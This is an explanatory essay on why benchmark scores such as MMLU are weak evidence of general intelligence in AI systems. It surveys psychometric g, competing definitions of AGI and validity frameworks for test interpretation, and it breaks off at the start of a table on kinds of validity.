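# Telling benchmark performance apart from general intelligence in AI systems

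## Benchmarks, mental abilities and general intelligence

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores alongside most new models, and readers often take a high score as evidence of general intelligence. Definitions of general intelligence differ, but readers roughly mean an ability that carries over to many kinds of problem, including kinds that are new to the system. Psychologists have drawn similar conclusions about people's minds from test scores since the early twentieth century, and AI researchers now borrow much of their vocabulary.

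### How a benchmark turns answers into a percentage

A widely used example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, which students collected by hand from practice exams and other free online sources. One high school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100; just subtracting 25 from 100 gives the wrong answer, A.

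A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. To put the question to one, the testers write it out after up to five solved examples from the same subject and end with the word "Answer". They then compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the likeliest letter as its choice. A correct letter earns one point and a wrong letter none. Nobody looks at the working, so a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. The score is the share of points earned:

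accuracy = 100 × (correct answers ÷ number of questions)

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered 43.9 per cent of the test set's 14,079 questions correctly.

That figure means little without comparisons. Random guessing among four options averages 25 per cent. Non-specialists on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8 per cent, using 95th-percentile marks from the real exams where they could find them and educated guesses for the rest.

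An average score also hides differences across subjects and questions. On MMLU, GPT-3 got 69 per cent in US foreign policy and 26 per cent, barely above chance, in college chemistry. Any MMLU score summarises a long row of ones and zeros, one for each question. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) starts from a table of such rows, covering 4,272 language models and 13,232 questions. Two models in a table like this could both score 50 per cent without a single correct answer in common. Psychologists had the same problem with school marks and dealt with it by studying the pattern of marks across subjects.

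### From pupils' marks to a general factor

Psychologists call reasoning a construct, which is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly. They infer it from performance they can observe, such as a pupil's mark in arithmetic. The following example uses five invented pupils and their marks out of 100 to show how the inference works.

| Pupil | French | Mathematics | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
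| Anna | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| Carla | 60 | 55 | 75 |
| Dev | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Ella | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. A correlation coefficient measures this tendency on a scale from −1 (high marks in one subject go with low marks in the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the marks rise together in a straight line). Here French and mathematics correlate at 0.88, French and music at 0.64, and mathematics and music at 0.53. All three correlations are positive, but individual pupils can be exceptions, such as Carla, who is the best musician but below the class average in mathematics.

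In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in real children, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared preparatory school pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. All fifteen pairs of measures correlated positively, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and tone discrimination. Spearman's best musician, like Carla, was "far from standing high intellectually". When scores on different tests all correlate positively across the people or systems that take them, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it recurs across test batteries, populations and cultures.

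If all the marks rise and fall together, one number per pupil can stand in for most of them. That number is the general factor, or *g*, a statistical dimension that summarises what the scores on many tests have in common. A common way to compute it is to put every subject on the same scale and then take a weighted total, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between pupils as possible. This total accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in the invented class's marks. Krakauer gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for real batteries of mental tests.

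*g* describes differences within a group, so it can't be calculated from one pupil's marks alone. It is also a statistical summary, which may or may not correspond to any single thing in the mind. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes the regularity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted the regularity but denied that a single capacity causes it. He proposed that the mind has a great many small independent processes, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. Spearman believed in a common "intellective function" but left its nature for later work.

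Spearman also noticed that correlations among students at Columbia University were weaker than at the school and fitted the expected pattern less well. He suggested that each student had by then picked a few studies and put most effort into those. How strongly scores correlate depends partly on what the test-takers have been practising, which is more relevant to machines than to schoolchildren.

In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the general power to see relations among things, new or old, as in working out an unfamiliar puzzle. Cattell thought that it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability, such as knowing what a word means, consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability builds these habits, but they then work without fresh insight. Brown (2016)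 reprints Cattell's definitions in *Hebb and Cattell* and argues from letters that Cattell adopted the idea from another psychologist, Donald Hebb, and renamed it.

The two usually go together, but injury can separate them. Brown describes a patient of Hebb's, a 30-year-old man who had had part of his right temporal lobe surgically removed eight years earlier. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests. He scored below the mean on tests such as mazes and block patterns, and failed one test completely. Hebb remarked that without these other tests, the man's conversation and his score on the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test of the day, could easily have been taken as proof that his mind was unimpaired.

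### Competence without preparation

Neither a benchmark score nor a general factor is enough to predict how a system will handle a situation it was not prepared for. The idea that handling such situations is the real mark of understanding goes back at least to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people or better but would still "inevitably fail in others". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet contrasts two later definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, is about machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them. The other, which goes back to John McCarthy, is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

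Systems can be unprepared for a task to different degrees. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs using thousands of labelled photographs can handle new instances of a known task when it sorts photographs it hasn't seen before. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen handles unfamiliar situations across a whole family of tasks. Chollet places at the far end of this range the ability to handle entirely new tasks, which share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also insists on counting the developer's preparation along with the system's. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet credits the programmer with passing the test, because the programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written the solution into the code.

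Chollet matches this far end of the scale to the general factor. That is reasonable for people, because intelligence testing assumes that candidates have not rehearsed the tasks. But *g* can be calculated from any table of scores. If every candidate had rehearsed every test, some more thoroughly than others, their scores could still rise and fall together and produce a strong general factor. It is therefore better to distinguish performance on a benchmark, the general factor, and competence in situations a system was not prepared for. These three tend to occur together in ordinary people, but they need not in machines.

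Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some broader ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. A chess program can beat every human opponent and still be unable to begin a French exam, because the intelligence that went into it was its programmers'. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. The historian Pamela McCorduck recorded a common complaint by defenders of AI about arguments of this kind, which is that whenever a machine did something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". The complaint would be fair against anyone who would accept no performance as evidence of intelligence, but it has less force against Chollet, who specifies in advance the kind of performance that would count.

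Inflexibility is harder to detect in a system with broad knowledge. Suppose a program has absorbed most of what people have written about history, law and medicine, but adapts badly. It will do well on many tests of learned knowledge, so it will also score high on any general factor computed from them. Only a problem unlike any in its training data will reveal that it adapts badly. Hendrycks and colleagues found a small example in GPT-3 in 2020. The model correctly completed the standard rule for the order of arithmetical operations, but when prompted with (1 + 1) × 2, it gave 3. Models have long been able to do sums like this one, but the example shows how a system can reproduce a rule and fail to apply it.

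Conversely, a quick learner who knows little can score poorly. The Mechanical Turk workers scored more than nine points below GPT-3 on MMLU, mostly because they didn't know subjects like college chemistry and professional law. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-3 was better equipped to start an unfamiliar job or find its way around a strange kitchen. A bright child would score even lower, but might overtake them all after a few years of schooling. MMLU doesn't measure this ability to learn, because each question ends once it is answered.

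### How scores came to stand for intelligence

The modern practice of judging machines by their performance is usually traced to Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, which his imagined respondent takes about thirty seconds to answer and gets wrong by 100. He expected that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

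Turing's imitation game differed from a benchmark in that the interrogator could raise almost any subject, so nobody could study the questions beforehand. Chollet points out a drawback of this openness, which is that the verdict rests with human judges who have no agreed definition of what they are judging. Researchers wanted tests they could repeat and results they could compare. Board games offered clear winners and losers. Benchmarks offered more, since every system faces the same items, the test is cheap to run, and another laboratory can check the result. Much of the field's progress came from using such repeatable tests, but their use also led people to treat success at chess, which had always been a sign of intelligence in a person, as the same sign in a program.

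One response to the narrowness of single games was to test many tasks at once. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and the top models passed the human level within a year. They passed it about as quickly on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. Hendrycks and colleagues took this speed as a sign that the tests were missing important parts of language understanding, and built MMLU to be much broader. To limit special preparation, they gave each model only a few worked examples, or none, instead of training it further on the task, as had been the practice. Chollet had argued in 2019 that as long as developers know the tasks in advance, a longer list measures more skills but not a different kind of thing. MMLU's format partly answers this objection because models are not drilled on the test's own practice set, but it cannot rule out earlier training on much the same material. The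 best models have since scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, and Krakauer notes that a benchmark can hardly distinguish between models at that level.

In 2023 a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck explicitly made the step from task performance to general intelligence in a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The team gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, dozens of challenges in fields such as mathematics, coding, medicine and law. One was to draw a unicorn. Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, describes the result as a loose assortment of geometric shapes in which Bubeck nonetheless saw a rudimentary form of reasoning. The team claimed not only that GPT-4 could handle a broad range of tasks but also that the tasks were new to it. Whether they were new depends on what the model learned from, which can't be determined from the quality of a drawing.

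People disagree about benchmark results partly because they disagree about what the words mean. At a 2026 workshop on AI measurement, participants were asked to stand in the part of the room that matched their view of provocative statements about AI, and they ended up scattered. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in a machine, or whether machines have such a property at all. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they meant to measure. They compare the usual reading of benchmark scores to a puzzle website that tells users they are smarter than 95 per cent of chief executives because they finished a sudoku quickly. The sudoku time may be accurate, but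 a claim about general intelligence needs further evidence.

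## Choosing what "general intelligence" means

It is hard to judge a claim that a machine has general intelligence without knowing what the speaker means by the term, and speakers often don't say. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, but neither gave a definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but still finds them unable to learn from experience. He seems to be using two standards, one based on performance and the other on learning.

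*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. OpenAI's charter uses the last of these, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition concerns usefulness to employers, while the dispute about intelligence itself involves five other meanings, and the same system can qualify under some of them but not others.

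### Breadth of human-level performance

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes to the title question of their February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In the university's account of the work, Johnson explains that they look for both breadth and depth, meaning ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance within those areas. They set no exact threshold, but people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it does arithmetic better than anyone.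 A system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work the way a brain does or surpass people, because we don't require any of that of each other.

Chen and colleagues propose judging whether machines understand in the same way we judge other people. We infer understanding from how people behave, talk and solve problems, and grow more confident as the evidence builds up. They sort this evidence into three tiers. At the lowest, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. Language models have passed this tier. In a Turing test that other researchers at the university reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The middle tier, expert performance, includes gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and Chen and colleagues place the best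 current models there. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues see no reason to demand these of machines, since few people ever achieve them.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. To critics who object that language models don't set their own goals, they reply that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. To those who say that intelligence needs a body, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They compare models' false statements to people's false memories. They concede that models need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept, but argue that a chess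 master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

Some of these replies are weaker than others. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Hawking was an embodied person with goals of his own. The radio alien shows at most that something without a body could be intelligent, not that it could be *generally* intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do but then treat the demand for bodily skills as a human-centred bias. The word "cognitive" in their definition gives them some basis for excluding those skills, but if human tasks set the standard, they still need to explain why they leave out the ones that involve moving about and handling things.

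The most detailed answer came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in Nature. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on familiar tests. The history matters less than they suggest, because Chen and colleagues state their definition openly and the older use of a word can't settle what a machine can do. But their objection to the evidence holds under either definition. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them, so high scores may be weak evidence of how a model performs on anything else.

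Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. This is good evidence that people and models can reach the same answers in different ways. But the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour in the cases where people and models were most likely to differ, so the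 result supports choosing test cases more carefully and only weakly supports giving up on behavioural evidence.

Other parts of their reply are less convincing. They cite an economist's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about ability, since a brilliant graduate whom nobody hires adds nothing to productivity either. They also played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open only through obscurity. But later in 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and obscurity can't explain why those had stayed open.

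The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, rejects defining intelligence by behaviour. He argues that a table storing a sensible answer to everything anyone could type would do every keyboard task as well as a person, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that when we judge other people's answers, we already know that a human brain produced them, probably without outside help. That knowledge is part of our evidence, and we lack it when we judge a machine. Maudlin accepts that a full table would be larger than the visible universe, so no real system could be one. But a model that had memorised the answers to the most common exam questions would fit on ordinary computers and could look like an expert until someone asked it something else.

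In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from the human case. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to understanding. On this view, to establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

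This sets a standard that no machine could meet, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too if we had a complete theory of the brain. Engineers can also know how they trained a model without knowing what it learned to do, and Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right, though, that researchers can examine a machine's internals, which they can't do with a stranger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information, which researchers test by altering the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. These interventions provide the strongest evidence about machine cognition, but there is still little of it, and hardly any for models that act as agents.

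Defining general intelligence as breadth is fair in that it asks no more of machines than of people. Its main drawback is that good performance is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that a model has access to vast amounts of data, memory and computing power that no person has, and likens judging it by its performance to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

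### A human-like range, and efficient learning

Some researchers require a human-like range of abilities, so a serious gap counts against a system however well it does elsewhere. In 2025 a group led by Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier led the work on the MMLU benchmark, defined AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. Krakauer explains that they based this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a detailed map of human mental abilities. The best argument for this approach is that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. A list of their abilities gives testers something definite to check, and a system can't make up for missing long-term memory with excellent exam results. The main drawback is that the list reflects the needs of one species. A machine gets no credit for powerful abilities that people lack, and it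 loses marks for lacking human abilities that it may never need. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about octopuses, which can control eight arms independently, though nobody considers humans less intelligent for being unable to do so.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had a related definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity". *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, explains why speed matters. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, and someone with unlimited time could solve it by trying one answer after another, so neither feat requires much intelligence. A learning standard has the advantage that developers can't meet it just by supplying more knowledge, but testers have to know what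 a system had learned before the test, which is difficult when it has read a large part of the internet. The chess-master example from Chen and colleagues is also a fair challenge to the standard, because a patient who needs a correct diagnosis has no reason to care how many cases the doctor needed to learn from. Measuring how efficiently a system learns is most useful for predicting how it will cope when its work changes.

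### Success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter also gave the most general definition. They surveyed about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

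An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total of how well it does in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any system that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess, including its rules for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
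- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means that the results for all the environments are added up, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

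The set of environments is infinite, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they also reward a preference for simple patterns.

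Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A modest learner that earns 0.5 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the third scores 0.075, about 77 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the basic program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

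Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Running them all can't settle the matter, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names it as the reason that universal intelligence is incomputable. Even if K were known, there would be infinitely many environments to try. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of them, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) looks for a practical substitute because the original isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

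Legg and Hutter defend their definition of intelligence, which is unusable in practice, by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which no one can fully check. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence that had an obvious pattern and still passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined by a fixed set of benchmarks, someone could build a system that passed them all without being intelligent. This is the best argument for keeping a definition that no test can fully capture.

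The definition has another weakness that better sampling won't fix. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the right choice of machine can bring any agent's score as close as one likes to its result in any single environment, so the chess computer Deep Blue could score very highly. Legg and Hutter's remedy is to require a very simple machine, but they admit that no elegant solution exists. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that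 environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a person would score.

### No useful single quantity

Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". One prominent supporter of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast in late 2025, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that evolution specialised human minds for what our species needed to survive, and that we feel general because we can't perceive the tasks that are beyond us. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026),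 he cites as evidence the fact that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization* with Goldfeder and two others. The paper supports this position with David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, there are 32 possible sequences of five zeros and ones. Two of them begin 0, 1, 0, 1, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so either prediction of the last digit is right for one of the two. The same is true after any other opening, so every rule for predicting the last digit is right for exactly half of the 32 sequences. A learner can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions suit those sequences. The paper also argues that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for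 each.

The theorems rule out excelling at everything when all possible problems count equally, but they leave open doing well across the great many problems that have some regularity, which Legg and Hutter's weights favour. The argument from resources also assumes that tasks compete with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help a system when the tasks share an underlying structure, and harms it when they make conflicting demands on it. How much performance a system loses by being general is therefore an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one set of tasks to another.

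Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which he thinks is true of the brain and, approximately, of today's large AI models. He added that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but people invented chess, science and the jumbo jet with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

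Goldfeder and colleagues respond that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever they could do in theory. This is the more useful point for interpreting test results, because no test gives a system unlimited time. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly notes on Daily Nous that a universal computer can run any program, but usually much more slowly than a machine built for it, which could make it much less intelligent if intelligence includes acting in time. LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in all domains, and told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

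Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills, so their proposal is similar to Chollet's, as they acknowledge. They don't define which tasks are useful, so two testers could choose different tasks and rank the same systems differently.

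Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the question of intelligence and measuring generality directly. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should perform well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results (realism). They keep only generality, which they define as a system's expected performance on a task drawn at random from the whole range of tasks it may face. As evidence that intelligence tests are a poor guide, they report that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't necessarily do best on practical tasks or in people's votes on which model gives better answers. If scores on different tasks are correlated, they think overlapping demands can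 explain it without any single capacity, much as Thomson argued against Spearman.

They illustrate the idea with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports have incompatible requirements. The successful engineer knew about polo in advance, so the example shows the value of broad preparation but not how the robot would cope with a sport that nobody had mentioned.

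The definition has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, and show that averaging over many independent tasks gives a more precise estimate, but the estimate still applies only to the range the testers sampled from. They also recognise that two systems with the same average can differ greatly, one failing on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they propose a further measure that is high when a system's successes fall within a narrow band of difficulty. Taken alone, this measure can score a weaker system far above a stronger one. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The measure describes how predictable a system's successes are, so it needs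 a separate measure of ability beside it.

The doubt behind these replacements is reasonable, whatever their faults. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on Chen and colleagues' argument, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On that view, AI may have reached human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a language model called Quill passes expert exams in law, medicine and mathematics, writes good software and converses fluently. It works only with text and forgets each conversation when it ends. It needs thousands of rounds to learn a new card game that most people pick up in ten.

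| Meaning of general intelligence | What to check | Verdict on Quill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth of human-level performance | Strong results in many fields | Yes. Slow learning and the lack of a body don't count against it. |
| A human-like range of abilities | Every major mental ability of a well-educated adult | No. It can't interpret pictures or form lasting memories. |
| Efficient learning of new skills | How little practice a new task takes | Poor, judging by the card game. Its exam results don't help. |
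| Success across all computable environments | Total reward, with simple environments counting most | Unknown. Nobody can calculate the score, and an estimate would depend on the reference machine. |
| No useful single quantity | Speed of adaptation to useful tasks (Goldfeder and colleagues), or average performance over a stated range of tasks (Dhar and colleagues) | No overall verdict. It adapts slowly to card games, and its average is high for written work but falls if the range includes pictures. |

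## Turning a score into a claim about ability

Quill, the imaginary model that passes expert exams but is slow to learn card games, answers 180 of the 200 questions on a law benchmark correctly. Its developers could use that result to make any of four claims:

1. Quill answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly.
2. Quill would answer about 90 per cent of all questions like these correctly.
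3. Quill is good at legal reasoning.
4. Quill has general intelligence.

Each claim goes further than the one before it and needs more evidence. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) set out this step-by-step way of checking conclusions drawn from educational tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies it to machine learning. It repeats Kane's comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

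### What each step needs

The first claim is only a report of what happened, provided the marking was accurate. In the second, the 200 questions are a sample, and the claim is about Quill's *expected* accuracy, the average it would reach over the whole population of questions the sample came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the observed figure a good estimate of the expected one. The questions must be independent of the model, so nobody may have trained it on them. They must be separate random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them to limit the effect of luck.

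That population is easy to misjudge. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that AIME scores wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Researchers have checked this step unusually well for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2019 a team built a new test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka find a similar pattern across other image collections, and conclude that ImageNet is a better guide to which model is best than to how well any model will do elsewhere. This is a problem for claims of human-level ability, because people's scores may not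 fall as much as the models' when the test changes.

The third claim attributes the performance to a particular ability, but several abilities may explain it equally well. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the same correct answers could show general legal reasoning, skill at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or a knack for patterns in questions from familiar sources. Distinguishing these explanations requires a different kind of task, such as finding the current law, comparing sources and writing a memo. Adding another thousand questions of the original kind might not help.

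Even a narrow label can cover very different results. Reynolds gives an invented example in which lawyers review an AI system's memos on two kinds of employment-law request. After the review, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses still has a substantive defect, compared with 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. Reynolds also gives a real case of a claim that went beyond the evidence. Vendors cited the way they had built their legal research tools to advertise them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

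The evidence needed for the fourth claim depends on what the developers mean by general intelligence. If they mean human-level performance across many fields, for example, the earlier steps have to hold in every field they count.

The separate pieces of evidence also have to be connected. A benchmark might test a bare model, while a law firm's trial tests a product that adds a search tool and a lawyer's review. Both studies can be sound, but Reynolds argues that good evidence for two separate steps doesn't automatically support the final conclusion. These studies cover different systems, so someone still has to show that the benchmark score predicts the trial's result.

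### Criteria, constructs and five kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work out which evidence a claim needs. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. Testers can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, but they can only infer a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a claim about a criterion and poor evidence for a claim about a construct. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made a related point in 1955 when they wrote that researchers validate a principle for making inferences rather than a test.

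Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65 per cent. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34 per cent, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The table uses GPQA to illustrate the framework's five kinds of validity.

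| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Example |
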